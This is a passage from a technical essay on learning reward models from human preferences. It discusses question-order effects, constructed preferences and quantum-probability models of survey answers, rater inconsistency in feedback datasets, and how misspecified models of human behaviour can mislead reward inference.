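In experiments on simulated data and on people's preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot replies, richer embeddings reduced the embedding loss but raised the agreement cost. The total was often lowest for an embedding of intermediate size. If richer features preserve every distinction that coarser ones make, they would never raise the total when the reward is fitted perfectly, because the reward need not depend on the extra detail. The rise probably reflects how the researchers fitted or restricted the rewards, so it is weaker evidence against rich features than it seems.

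Dong and colleagues also prove that training the embedding and reward together does not always find the best balance. Neither approach can recover information that is missing from the input, such as question order when it was not recorded.

### When question order creates the cycle

Pairwise learning has the same limitation. Munos and colleagues assume that P(A ≻ B) = 1 − P(B ≻ A), so swapping the two replies on the screen must not change which one people prefer. This condition does not involve question order, but the model cannot represent its effects either, because it stores one probability for each pair and prompt, whatever the respondent answered beforehand.

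Suppose everyone ranks the replies A, B, C after the candour question and C, B, A when the comparison comes first. The company doesn't record which came first, and the share of sessions that open with the candour question differs between pairs of replies.

| Pair | Sessions that open with the candour question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 80% | A wins 80% |
| B and C | 70% | B wins 70% |
| A and C | 40% | C wins 60% |

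No mixture of coherent rankings could produce these percentages. Everyone is coherent within each question order, but the mixture of orders differs from pair to pair. A preference model would reproduce the cycle perfectly, and the lottery would send B a sixth of the time, although nobody ranks B first in either order.

Using the same mixture of orders for every pair would remove this cycle. A would then win if the candour question came first in more than half of the sessions, and C would win if that question came first in fewer than half. If the company recorded the order and included it in the model's prompt, the model could learn both rankings. The company would still have to decide which ranking to use for someone who has only asked for feedback on a business plan.

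## Whether a stable preference lies behind the answers

To choose between the two rankings, the company has to know what the user wants, but the user may never have formed a view on blunt versus warm feedback. Pollsters face the same difficulty. In December 2008, 78% of Americans in one poll said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country. *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory* reports that the figure was 88% when the question came right after one about whether they approved of President George W. Bush's performance.

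On one view, each respondent was already satisfied or dissatisfied before the poll, and one of the two versions distorted some of their answers. On the other view, many people had never weighed up the state of the country and formed an opinion on the spot from whatever came to mind, including thoughts prompted by the Bush question.

The order terms, bounds and planners of earlier sections suit the first view, because they are meant to approximate a preference that exists before anyone asks. If the second view is right for the candour survey, a better correction cannot help. The company would have to decide the conditions under which people should form the preference it learns.

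### Preferences formed while answering

Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) sets out the second view. A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever the question makes salient. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) brings this literature to reward learning. It cites, among other evidence, the preference reversals that Lichtenstein and Slovic found in 1971, in which people choose A over B but give B the higher number when they rate each one separately. If people were reporting an existing ranking in both tasks, their answers would agree.

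They also describe a model by the political scientist John Zaller, in which people hold many considerations instead of a single attitude, and answer from a sample of them. Suppose a respondent can think of four points in favour of the blunt reply and six in favour of the warm one, and answers based on the first one that comes to mind. This person picks the blunt reply 40% of the time. If the candour question makes each of the four points 2.8 times as likely to come to mind as each of the six, they pick it 65% of the time.

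An order term of 1.024 in the log-odds has the same effect, since e to the power 1.024 is about 2.8. The two accounts therefore predict the same survey results. They differ on whether the respondent has a correct answer once the order effect is removed. In Zaller's model, a stable stock of considerations lies behind the answers, but it doesn't yield a ranking until someone decides how easily each consideration should come to mind.

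A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the matter. Philip Converse introduced the idea in 1964, after finding that many people's answers to the same policy questions at different times were almost uncorrelated on many issues. People answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues want to distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences because the remedies differ. The learner can infer something about the respondent from a constructed preference as long as the frame stays the same, but it can infer nothing from a non-attitude. In the Boltzmann model, a non-attitude corresponds to a rationality parameter of zero.

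### The inner rational agent

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise economists who try to recover a person's true preferences by removing the effects of error. They argue that this treats a human being as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe in such an agent. In their main example, a cafeteria customer picks whichever dessert is on prominent display. They imagine a version of this customer, SuperReasoner, with unlimited attention, information and self-control. SuperReasoner might still want cake more when it is at the front of the counter, because wanting something more when it is in view isn't a failure of reasoning.

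The same could be true of the respondent who picks the blunt reply only after the candour question. A person who has just thought about candour may like a blunt reply more, without having misread anything or made a logical error. An analyst who looks for the answer this person would give without error might find a different answer for each question order.

Defenders of stable preferences can reply that many answers stay the same under every change of frame anyone has tried. Someone who picks a useful reply over a page of gibberish will do so in any question order. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's criticism is also weaker against P*, the ranking that no answer contradicts, because P* does not depend on any claim about an inner agent and leaves contested pairs unranked. The criticism becomes strong again when the analyst discards answers as mistakes.

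*Question order effects* describes a German survey with two questions about political solidarity, one on Germany and one on Europe. When the question on Germany came first, 60.9% agreed strongly with it, compared with 56.7% when it came second. For the question on Europe, the figures were 51.3% and 55.7%. Neither difference was statistically significant. This is some evidence that attitudes are robust, but the figures are totals, which can stay the same while individuals switch in opposite directions.

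### A regular pattern in order effects

On 6 and 7 September 1997, the polling company Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy and whether Al Gore was. Half answered the Clinton question first, and the other half answered the Gore question first. Wang and Busemeyer (2013) report the results in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*.

| | Asked first | Asked second |
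|---|---|---|
| Clinton is honest | 50% | 57% |
| Gore is honest | 68% | 60% |
| Gap | 18 points | 3 points |

When people judged Clinton or Gore second, his rating moved towards the other man's. Among people who answered yes or no to both questions, Wang and Busemeyer found that 22.1% approved of only one man when Clinton came first, and 22.5% did when Gore came first. The order changed how many people said yes to both or no to both, but hardly changed how many gave mixed answers.

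They call this the QQ equality, for "quantum question". For two yes-or-no questions X and Y, it is

p(X yes, Y no) + p(X no, Y yes) = p(Y yes, X no) + p(Y no, X yes)

where each bracket lists the questions in the order in which people answer them. The equality has no parameters to adjust, so a researcher can test it without fitting a model to the data.

In *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments* (2014), Wang, Solloway and colleagues tested the equality on two laboratory experiments and 70 nationally representative surveys, each with 651 to 3,006 participants. According to Inside Science, the surveys were the Clinton–Gore poll, three other Gallup polls, and 66 surveys that the Pew Research Center ran from 2001 to 2011. Wang and colleagues report strong support for the equality.

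Support here means that the two sides did not differ by more than chance would allow, a test that is stricter in a larger sample. In the Clinton–Gore poll, chance alone could have produced a difference of about 5.5 percentage points, so the observed difference of 0.3 is impressively small. One laboratory experiment in Wang and Busemeyer's 2013 paper, with 224 participants, also passed despite a difference of 7.6 points, because its margin of error was about 12.

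### Why a quantum model predicts the equality

Wang and Busemeyer borrow the rules that physicists use for probability when one measurement disturbs the next, but they do not claim that the brain is a quantum computer. In their model, a person's state of belief is an arrow of length 1, and each possible answer is a direction in the same space or, in richer versions, a plane or something larger. Giving an answer projects the arrow onto that answer, and the squared length of the projection is the chance of giving it. The projection, stretched back to length 1, becomes the new state of belief, from which the person answers the next question.

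In two dimensions, "yes" and "no" to X are perpendicular lines, and so are "yes" and "no" to Y. Let θ be the angle between the two "yes" lines, which is also the angle between the two "no" lines. After a person answers X, their state lies on the line for that answer, so they give the same answer to Y with probability cos²θ and the opposite answer with probability sin²θ. The angle doesn't depend on which question comes first, so the share of mixed answers is the same in either order.

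For example, Wang and Busemeyer set θ to 45° and choose a starting state in which 70% would call Clinton honest if asked about him first, and 96% would call Gore honest if asked about him first. Each figure falls to 50% when that man comes second. The order effects are large, yet in either order half of the respondents call one man honest but not the other.

A short calculation covers any number of dimensions. Let E be the projection for "yes" to X, F the projection for "yes" to Y, and I the operation that leaves the state alone. The projections for "no" are then I − E and I − F. The chance of giving the same answer twice, with X first, depends on the state only through

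EFE + (I − E)(I − F)(I − E) = I − E − F + EF + FE

The order-dependent term EFE cancels. The right-hand side stays the same if E and F are swapped, so matching answers are equally common in both orders, and so are mixed ones. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) notes that the equality holds automatically in every quantum model that uses projections of this kind.

### Challenges to the quantum account

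The simplest version of the model, in which each answer is a single line, does not fit the Clinton–Gore poll that inspired it. Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2015), in *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect*, derived stricter equations for this version, which require the second answer to match the first equally often after a yes and after a no. In the poll, 92% of those who said yes to Clinton then said yes to Gore, but only 62% of those who said no to Clinton then said no to Gore. Models with more dimensions avoid this problem and still imply the QQ equality.

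The equality failed in a July 1999 Gallup poll that asked whether the baseball players Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson should be eligible for the Hall of Fame. The share of mixed answers differed by 15 points between the two orders. Wang and Busemeyer reply that their derivation assumes that only the previous answer changes the person's state, whereas in this poll the interviewer also read out background on each player's gambling scandal before asking about him. *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015) counters that the background can be counted as part of each question, and that the equality should hold for these longer questions too.

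The condition matters for reward learning because raters read two new replies before every comparison. *Yes, Prime Minister, question order does matter* (2024) examines another case that involves more than two bare questions. The polling company Ipsos used questions from a television comedy in which a civil servant explains how a series of leading questions can produce opposite results. The paper finds that quantum rules do not explain the results so simply, but it doesn't rule them out.

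Repeated questions pose a further problem, because people who answer X, then Y, then X again may well repeat their first answer. *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* (2014) argues that the standard quantum rules can't accommodate both order effects and answers that repeat reliably. In the 45° example, someone who says yes to X and then answers Y has only a 50% chance of saying yes to X again. Busemeyer and Wang tested this on 325 people and 12 sets of issues in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?* (2017). They report that an intervening question does make the repeated answer less certain, as their theory predicts.

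Other researchers have extended the theory to more general quantum measurements. *Open systems, quantum probability and logic for quantum-like modeling* (2023) describes a proof by Ozawa and Khrennikov that such measurements can combine order effects, repeatable answers and the QQ equality. But Lebedev and Khrennikov (2018), in *Quantum-like modeling of the order effect in decision making*, found that the equality can fail for a broader class of measurements. Quantum theory as a whole therefore doesn't predict the equality, which was the sharp prediction that made the original model interesting.

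### Fixed opinions can produce the same pattern

The quantum model fits the constructed-preference view well, since the person has no definite answer until the question is asked. But the QQ equality is not clear evidence for that view, because *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* responds to Wang and colleagues with models based on ordinary probability, in which people may repeat a choice.

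In a simple model of this sort, everyone has fixed opinions. Suppose 48% of people think both men are honest, 5% only Clinton, 28% only Gore, and 19% neither. Two-thirds of each group report both opinions accurately. The other third answer the first question accurately and repeat that answer for the second. Mixed answers therefore come only from two-thirds of the 33% who think just one man is honest. That is 22% of people in either order, so the QQ equality holds exactly.

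| Answers | Gallup, Clinton first | Model, Clinton first | Gallup, Gore first | Model, Gore first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 49.0% | 49.7% | 56.3% | 57.3% |
| Only Clinton | 4.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| Only Gore | 17.7% | 18.7% | 19.9% | 18.7% |
| Neither | 28.9% | 28.3% | 21.3% | 20.7% |

These invented numbers come within 1.3 percentage points of every Gallup figure. If this model is right, people's true opinions are their answers to whichever question came first. If the quantum model is right, people had no opinion to report. Someone could also argue that people judge a politician better after thinking about another one, in which case the second answers deserve more trust. The equality is not evidence for any one of these readings over the others.

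The candour survey could show the same regularity. Suppose the company cross-tabulates its answers and finds the following.

| Answers | Candour question first | Comparison first |
|---|---|---|
| Candour matters, picks blunt reply | 60% | 35% |
| Candour matters, picks warm reply | 20% | 20% |
| Candour doesn't matter, picks blunt reply | 5% | 5% |
| Candour doesn't matter, picks warm reply | 15% | 40% |

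A quarter of respondents give mixed answers in each order, so the equality holds, but the blunt reply gets 65% in one order and 40% in the other. A precise law for how order changes answers can help predict the next survey, but it doesn't establish whether 65%, 40% or neither is the share of people who prefer the blunt reply.

### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

Coherent answers can also mislead. In "Coherent Arbitrariness" (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, a cordless trackball and two wines. The students first said whether they would buy each product for a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay for it. The fifth of students with the lowest digits offered about $16 on average for the keyboard, and the fifth with the highest offered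 about $56. Yet almost all the students offered more for the keyboard than for the trackball, and more for the better wine than for the ordinary one.

The arbitrary number set the overall level of the students' prices, and they then priced related products sensibly relative to one another. A reward model trained on one student's answers would fit a consistent set of values, and nothing in those answers would show that a different number would have tripled some of the values. Consistent answers given under one framing are therefore weak evidence of a stable preference.

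The size of the effect is in doubt. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the procedure with common goods in 2012 and found very weak anchoring. The original result is also only a partial problem for reward learning, because the keyboard ranked above the trackball even when the anchor changed. A learner could have got that ranking right from the answers, but not how much better the keyboard was.

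### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable answers in two datasets of human feedback: PRISM, which contains people's scores for chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, which contains ratings from 0 to 100 of how harmful a prompt is. They used a language model's numerical representation of text to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

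| Dataset | Pairs compared | Inconsistent pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 | 19.9% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 | 35.7% |

Neither percentage measures only self-contradiction. An appendix applies the same similarity threshold to a pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs and finds 54.9% inconsistent, so the result depends heavily on which pairs are counted. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, only 65 had the same prompt and the same reply, and people may reasonably score different replies differently. In PluriHarms, 392 of the 673 comparisons involved prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues judged unequal in harm.

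The other 281 comparisons are more informative, because the two prompts made the same request in different words. Scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of them and by more than 30 points in 17%. One rater gave 100 to a request for help with dangerous tampering at a nuclear reactor and 0 to a rewording of it. Two versions of a question about finding security flaws in software had similar average ratings, 48.2 and 49.3, but 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. The averages were close because individual raters moved in opposite directions. If wording counts as a frame, this pattern also casts doubt on frame monotonicity, the assumption that a frame moves everyone in the same direction.

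To find out what caused the PRISM inconsistencies, Ghafouri and colleagues read and classified the 44 cases in which a person had scored the same reply from the same model to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart.

| Classification | Cases | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 57% | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 32% | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
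| Measurement artefact | 4 | 9% | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 2% | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

The table covers only cases selected for being inconsistent, so it doesn't show how common non-attitudes are among all answers. The categories also depend on the coders' judgement. They labelled a case a non-attitude largely because they could not imagine anyone having a preference about such content, which helps explain why they put all 18 cases of small talk in that category. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look identical. Some raters may also have had reasons that the coders missed, since the same reply can deserve different scores at different points in a conversation.

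Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the most inconsistent PluriHarms raters changes the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. More consistent raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency skews towards leniency, a bias that ordinary noise models would not capture.

This result needs caution because the filter uses different prompts on the same theme, such as privacy, rather than repeated questions. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme with how much they vary across random sets of prompts that the person rated. Someone who carefully separates mild privacy questions from serious ones could therefore count as inconsistent, and removing such people might make the verdicts stricter without making them more accurate. In separate simulations reported in an appendix, 17 verdicts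 changed with only the more consistent half of raters and 11 with only the less consistent half, but the appendix does not explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%.

These experiments test repetition and wording but not question order, so they don't show how often an earlier question changes a preference label. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering or reweighting answers would improve a reward model. A developer could object that a richer noise model, with separate terms for raters and items, would account for all of these inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the categories need different treatment. They recommend discarding non-attitudes, redesigning questions that lead people to construct preferences, and fixing the task where raters misunderstand it. That is a good reason to diagnose the problem before choosing a model, if the diagnosis is reliable.

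### What could settle the matter for one question

The dispute probably has no general answer, since people have firm views on some things and none on others. For a particular question, such as whether people prefer a blunt reply or a warm one, the company could learn a lot by asking the same people more than once, in a random order each time.

Two populations that give identical results in the original survey would then look very different. In the first, 40% always pick the blunt reply, 35% always pick the warm one, and 25% pick the blunt one only after the candour question. In the second, everyone picks the blunt reply with probability 65% after the candour question and 40% otherwise, independently each time.

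| Two comparisons by the same person | Same answer, first population | Same answer, second population |
|---|---|---|
| Candour question first both times | 100% | 54.5% |
| Comparison first both times | 100% | 52% |
| Once in each order | 75% | 47% |

Most people in the first population have a stable choice, but nobody in the second does, and the second group's answers are barely more consistent than coin tosses.

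The repeats have to be far enough apart that people don't answer from memory. For routine checks, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between or in another session. For high-stakes applications and for datasets that many others will use, they recommend repeating 20–30% after one or two weeks. They estimate that the lightest version would add about $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. The drawback of waiting weeks is that some people will have changed their minds for good reasons. A control group that gets the same order both times would show how many.

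Retesting identifies the people whose answers follow the order, but not what they prefer, if anything. Giving people time to reflect could help show that. The company could randomly assign people to an order, let them think about both replies for several days, and ask them to compare the replies again. If the order had only hidden an existing preference, the two groups should end up with similar answers, for example with 52% of each choosing the blunt reply. If people build on whatever they thought of first, the groups should still differ, perhaps with 60% of one and 45% of the other choosing it.

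Agreement would give the company a target that no longer depends on its own schedule, but it would not prove that the preference already existed, since reflection may lead people to form the same new preference from either starting point. Agreement could also reflect a shared mistake, such as the one about the reply with its ending cut off. It also would not show that people had the same question in mind. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive, and both can apply their own meaning with perfect consistency.

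If the groups' answers still differed after people had reflected, the company would have good evidence that many respondents have no preference between the replies that is independent of question order. It would then need another reason for choosing an order. For instance, it might give more weight to the answers of people who compared the replies first, on the grounds that most people who share a business plan have not just answered a question about candour.

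## Whether the assumptions can be tested, and what a wrong one costs

Given the same survey, a company that trusts only the comparison-first answers will send the warm reply B, while one that keeps the whole range from 40% to 65% and minimises its worst-case regret will send the blunt reply A. To choose between these approaches, we need to know which assumptions further data could overturn and how much harm a false assumption does.

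### What data can refute

Frame exogeneity, the assumption that question order is unrelated to how people would answer, is the easiest to satisfy because the company can assign the order by coin toss. The company can still check for faults in the assignment by comparing the two groups on traits it recorded before the survey. If 70% of one large group and 50% of the other are experienced users, the assignment probably went wrong. The same check can reveal a problem in labels collected without a coin toss, but groups that match on recorded traits may still differ in others.

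The company can test one consequence of frame monotonicity without asking anyone twice. If the candour question never moves anyone from A to B, A's share must be at least as high after that question in every group of users. Suppose A's share rises from 40% to 65% overall but falls from 60% to 50% among lawyers. With random assignment and enough lawyers, the question must have moved at least 10% of them from A to B. A rise in every group would not prove monotonicity, because opposite movements within a group can partly cancel.

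The company needs each person's answer in both orders to see who moves against the frame, and it has to allow for careless answers. Suppose monotonicity holds for the answers people mean to give, with 40% always meaning A, 35% always meaning B and 25% following the order. If each answer has a 5% chance of being a slip, about 3.6% of people will still appear to move against the frame. The company can estimate how often people slip by giving a control group the same order twice, in which case 9.5% of the group will change their answer. The results count against monotonicity only if the share of people who appear to move against the frame is well above what slips would produce. Ghafouri and colleagues found that individual raters moved in opposite directions when the wording of a prompt changed, so the test is worth running for question order too.

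Choices can neither establish nor refute the consistency principle, the assumption that people prefer what they choose under every frame. Suppose a respondent picks reply A whichever reply comes first while the page cuts off the end of reply B, then picks B once the company repairs the page. An analyst can reconcile this change with the principle by counting the faulty page as another frame. The respondent's choices then differ between frames, so the principle does not apply to them. An analyst can explain away any choice that seems to contradict the principle in the same way. Evidence that respondents did not know what B advised is stronger evidence against the principle, but only for an analyst who already accepts that such ignorance makes a choice a mistake.

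Choice data also cannot be used to test frame separability, the assumption that question order does not change which reply a person prefers. Someone whose preference really changes with the order can give exactly the same answers as someone with a fixed preference who is misled by the order.

Fitting a model of the order effect requires further assumptions, some of which data can refute. If the candour question changes each reply's score by a fixed amount, its effects on the log-odds must add up. For example, if it shifts A against B by 1.024, and B against the praise-only reply C by 0.5, it must shift A against C by 1.524. A measured shift of 0.6 between A and C would refute the model. Even if the model passed, the company still couldn't test how it divides A's score between reward and the effect of the order, and that division decides which reply is better.

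### What it means to tolerate a wrong model

Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will ever have a model of human behaviour without errors, since a complete one would answer many of the main questions of psychology and decision science. What matters, then, is how far a slightly wrong model can mislead the learner. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set up the problem with two planners. The planner g really produces the person's behaviour, while f is the planner that the learner assumes. If the true reward function is R*, the learner sees the behaviour g(R*) and settles on some reward function R_h that explains it:

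f(R_h) = g(R*)

The learner is robust to the difference between f and g if every R_h that satisfies this equation is close enough to R*. The definition also requires f to give a close enough answer when it is the correct model, and g never to produce behaviour that is impossible under f.

"Close enough" can mean that R_h and R* have the same best policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies the same way.

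| Learner's assumption | Finds the right best policies if | Ranks all policies correctly if |
|---|---|---|
| The person follows the Boltzmann model | The person sometimes takes every option and takes the best ones most often | The person follows the Boltzmann model, with any β |
| The person is optimal | The assumption is exactly right | Never guaranteed, even if the assumption is right |

Suppose A is the best of three replies, B is second and C is worst, but a person picks A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann model will correctly rank A first but will wrongly rank C above B.

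The Boltzmann model does not tolerate a strong order effect. If a person usually picks reply A in one order and reply B in the other, and the order does not change which reply is better, they usually pick the worse reply in one of the orders. The model also tolerates a wrong β only when the same value is used for all of a person's behaviour. In the candour survey, using different values of β for the two question orders was enough to reverse the ranking.

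### A slightly wrong discount rate

The discount rate γ is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. In 2022, Skalse and Abate presumed that a learner with nearly the right γ would end up with nearly the right policies, but in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) they proved that this isn't guaranteed. They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale where 1 means the opposite ranking of policies and about 0.5 is typical of unrelated functions. In any environment where actions affect what happens next, any error in γ, however small, rules out a guarantee for the standard models of behaviour that the distance between the learned and true reward functions will stay below 0.5.

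Their explanation uses three states, which could describe someone with a draft business plan. The person can submit it now for a reward of 0, or revise it and submit it one step later. Let a be the reward for revising, which is negative because revising is work, and let b be the reward for submitting the revised plan. Revising is then worth

a + γb

Suppose the person's real γ is 0.90, a is −0.4 and b is 1. Revising is worth 0.5, so a person who follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1 revises about 62% of the time. A learner that assumes γ is 0.91 can fit that rate with any a and b for which a + 0.91b = 0.5.

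| Reward function | a | b | Value of revising if γ is 0.91 | Value of revising if γ is 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | −0.4 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Learned, with small rewards | −0.41 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Learned, with large rewards | −90.5 | 100 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

Both learned functions fit the behaviour perfectly. But if the company later plans with the correct rate, the best plan under the function with large rewards is to submit the draft unrevised.

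To see why this can always happen, write γ₁ for the assumed rate and γ₂ for the true one. Take any learned function, add γ₁x to a and subtract x from b. At the assumed rate, the value of revising changes by

γ₁x − γ₁x = 0

so the new function explains the behaviour equally well. At the true rate, the value changes by

γ₁x − γ₂x = (γ₁ − γ₂)x

Since x can be any number, even a tiny difference between the rates can reverse the recommendation. In the table, x is −99 and the change is −0.99.

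The theorem also covers a company that keeps using the wrong rate, although in this small example it would still recommend revising. The same problem arises when the learner is slightly wrong about where actions lead, for the same reason that learned rewards may not transfer to a new market.

As in the new market, the reversal occurs only when large rewards almost cancel. If b had to lie between −1 and 1, an error of 0.01 in the rate could change the value of revising by at most 0.01. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions may remove such cases, as long as the true one is still included. In the extreme case where only one step ever earns a reward, the discount rate does not affect which policies are best. Their theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it does not show that learners usually go wrong.

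The standard noisy models can also provably fail after an arbitrarily small change in the observed behaviour. If A's reward exceeds B's by 0.01, people choose A 50.25% of the time, and if B's exceeds A's by 0.01, they choose A 49.75% of the time. Mistaking one case for the other reverses the ranking, although choosing the worse option loses only 0.01 in reward. Excluding very small reward functions does not prevent this, because large rewards can also nearly cancel.

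### When a better model gives a better reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, although they also start with a worst case. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. Someone whose reward parameter θ is near 0 prefers low numbers, and someone with θ near 1 prefers high ones. The learner assumes the Boltzmann model, which is correct except when θ is below 0.001. In that range, the person is also drawn to numbers extremely close to 1. After a single choice of exactly 1, the learner infers that θ is near 1, although the true value may be near 0.

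The two models can be almost identical because the interval is so narrow. Hong and colleagues multiply the weight of numbers inside it by a billion, but if the interval is a trillionth wide, someone with θ near 0 still lands in it only about three times in 10,000. The error is as large as it could be, but it requires a bias at exactly the point the learner happens to observe.

Under a further condition, Hong and colleagues prove that the error in the reward stays in proportion to the error in the model. The condition is strong log-concavity, which means that if we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward parameters, the curve bends downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Roughly, once raising a parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further cannot make the action attractive again. If both the true planner and the assumed one meet the condition,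 then

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × D

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the person's real choice probabilities are from those the assumed model predicts for the true reward. D is zero when the two match.

The condition can fail even without a strange bias. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which moving up is the best action when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6, so raising θ makes the action worse and then better again.

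The candour survey shows that an error within the bound can still reverse a ranking. Suppose the true reward gap is 0.107 in favour of A, the order effect is symmetric, and the company trains an ordinary Bradley–Terry model on the comparison-first answers alone. At the true gap, the model predicts that 52.7% of people will choose A, but 40% do, so D is about 0.032. If gaps can range from −1 to 1, c is about 0.148, and the bound limits the error in the gap to about 0.66. The company learns a gap of −0.405, which is off by 0.512 and favours the wrong reply.

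The company could not have discovered this by checking how well its model fits, because the trained model predicts exactly the 40% that the company observed. It also could not have calculated D, because that requires the model's prediction for the true reward, and the company does not know the true reward.

Hong and colleagues also bound the effect of a wrong discount rate. Their result is compatible with the theorem of Skalse and Abate, despite an apparent conflict, because they assume that only one reward function fits the data best, which excludes the business plan example. They also limit the size of rewards. But their bound can be very loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and rates of 0.90 and 0.91, it allows D to be as high as 4.4, more than a hundred times its value in the candour survey.

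Skalse and Abate object to measuring error by the squared distance between rewards. Doubling every reward can produce a large distance without changing any ranking, while two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together but rank the options in opposite orders. This matters for the candour survey because the company uses the sign of the gap to choose which reply to send.

Hong and colleagues tested their theory in small grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. They simulated players who misjudged the physics, discounted the future too steeply or were still learning the game. The error in the inferred reward generally grew as the assumed behaviour diverged from the true behaviour, and the researchers found no sign that small errors in the model caused large errors in the reward.

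Hong and colleagues then collected games from ten people, who often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. A neural network learned to imitate the pooled games, and the learner had to infer the location of the landing pad from the network's behaviour. As the researchers blended more of this network into the learner's assumed model, the estimated location became more accurate. The result is encouraging, but they improved the model by adding more of the same network that had produced the behaviour. An analyst with a new theory of a bias has no guarantee that using it will make the model more accurate. The experimenters had also set the players' goal, so nobody had to establish what the players wanted.

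### When a bias reveals more than rational behaviour

A person's errors can help a learner that models them correctly, and *Human irrationality* proves that the advantage over learning from a rational person can be as large as possible. Suppose one option is worth 0 and the other is worth θ, an unknown positive whole number. A rational person always takes the second option, so the learner can't infer anything about θ from their choices. But if the person follows the Boltzmann model, a learner that knows β and sees enough choices can identify θ exactly from how often the person takes the second option.

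The effect also appears in a simulated driving task from the same 2021 work. A driver wants to merge into another lane while keeping up speed, and the learner has to work out which of four weights the driver puts on speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight. Those who planned only three steps ahead drove off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. Of the 1.386 units of information needed to identify the weight exactly, the learner gained 0.696 from the drivers who planned three steps ahead and 0.004 from those who planned seven.

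The learner had exact information about how far ahead each driver planned. In other simulations, *Human irrationality* reports that treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy could be worse than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the learner's initial beliefs. For example, a short-sighted person may head for a small reward because they never consider a larger one further away. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann model will estimate that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the larger one.

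In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but got its strength wrong still beat one that assumed the Boltzmann model. Confusing two forms of short-sightedness (planning only a few steps ahead and discounting the future steeply) also did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness altogether.

This supports modelling a bias when its direction is known. In the candour survey the direction is unknown, and getting it wrong is more serious than getting the strength wrong, because a mistaken direction can reverse the ranking.

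### Choosing between a model and a set

The usual methods give the company one reward function and, as Lazzati and Metelli point out, no estimate of how much it could lose by relying on that function. A set of reward functions provides such an estimate, but the estimate holds only if the true function is in the set, so it doesn't cover errors in the assumptions used to build the set. If the company assumes monotonicity, its regret from sending A is at most 0.405. But if 10% of people move against the frame, as few as 30% may prefer A, and the regret could be as high as 0.847.

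A wide set can also ignore what people already know. For example, an analyst can tell without an experiment that a page with its ending missing gives worse evidence than a complete one. When there is independent evidence like this about the direction of a bias, a model that uses it is likely to do better than a set that ignores it. But a set is the better choice if the only support for a model is that it fits the answers, because a model with the opposite ranking may fit equally well.

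An experiment could compare the two approaches if the experimenters knew the right answers. They could give respondents a scoring rule with set values for candour and warmth, and pay them for choosing the reply with the higher score. A coin toss would decide whether respondents first answer a leading question about candour, and the replies would be long enough to make mistakes common. The experimenters would develop each method on half of the pairs and test it on the other half.

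Suppose the model picks the wrong reply for 10 of 100 test pairs. The set recommends a reply for 60 pairs, wrongly in one case, and leaves the other 40 to a human expert who is always right. The set avoids nine mistakes but needs 40 referrals, so it is better than the model if a referral is less than 22.5% as bad as a mistake. If the model made only two mistakes and the set still made one, the threshold would be 2.5%.

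The experimenters should also test both methods with a new leading question. A model that captured the real cause of the bias should still work, but one that learned only the effect of the original question might fail. The set should still contain the correct scores if its assumptions hold for the new question.

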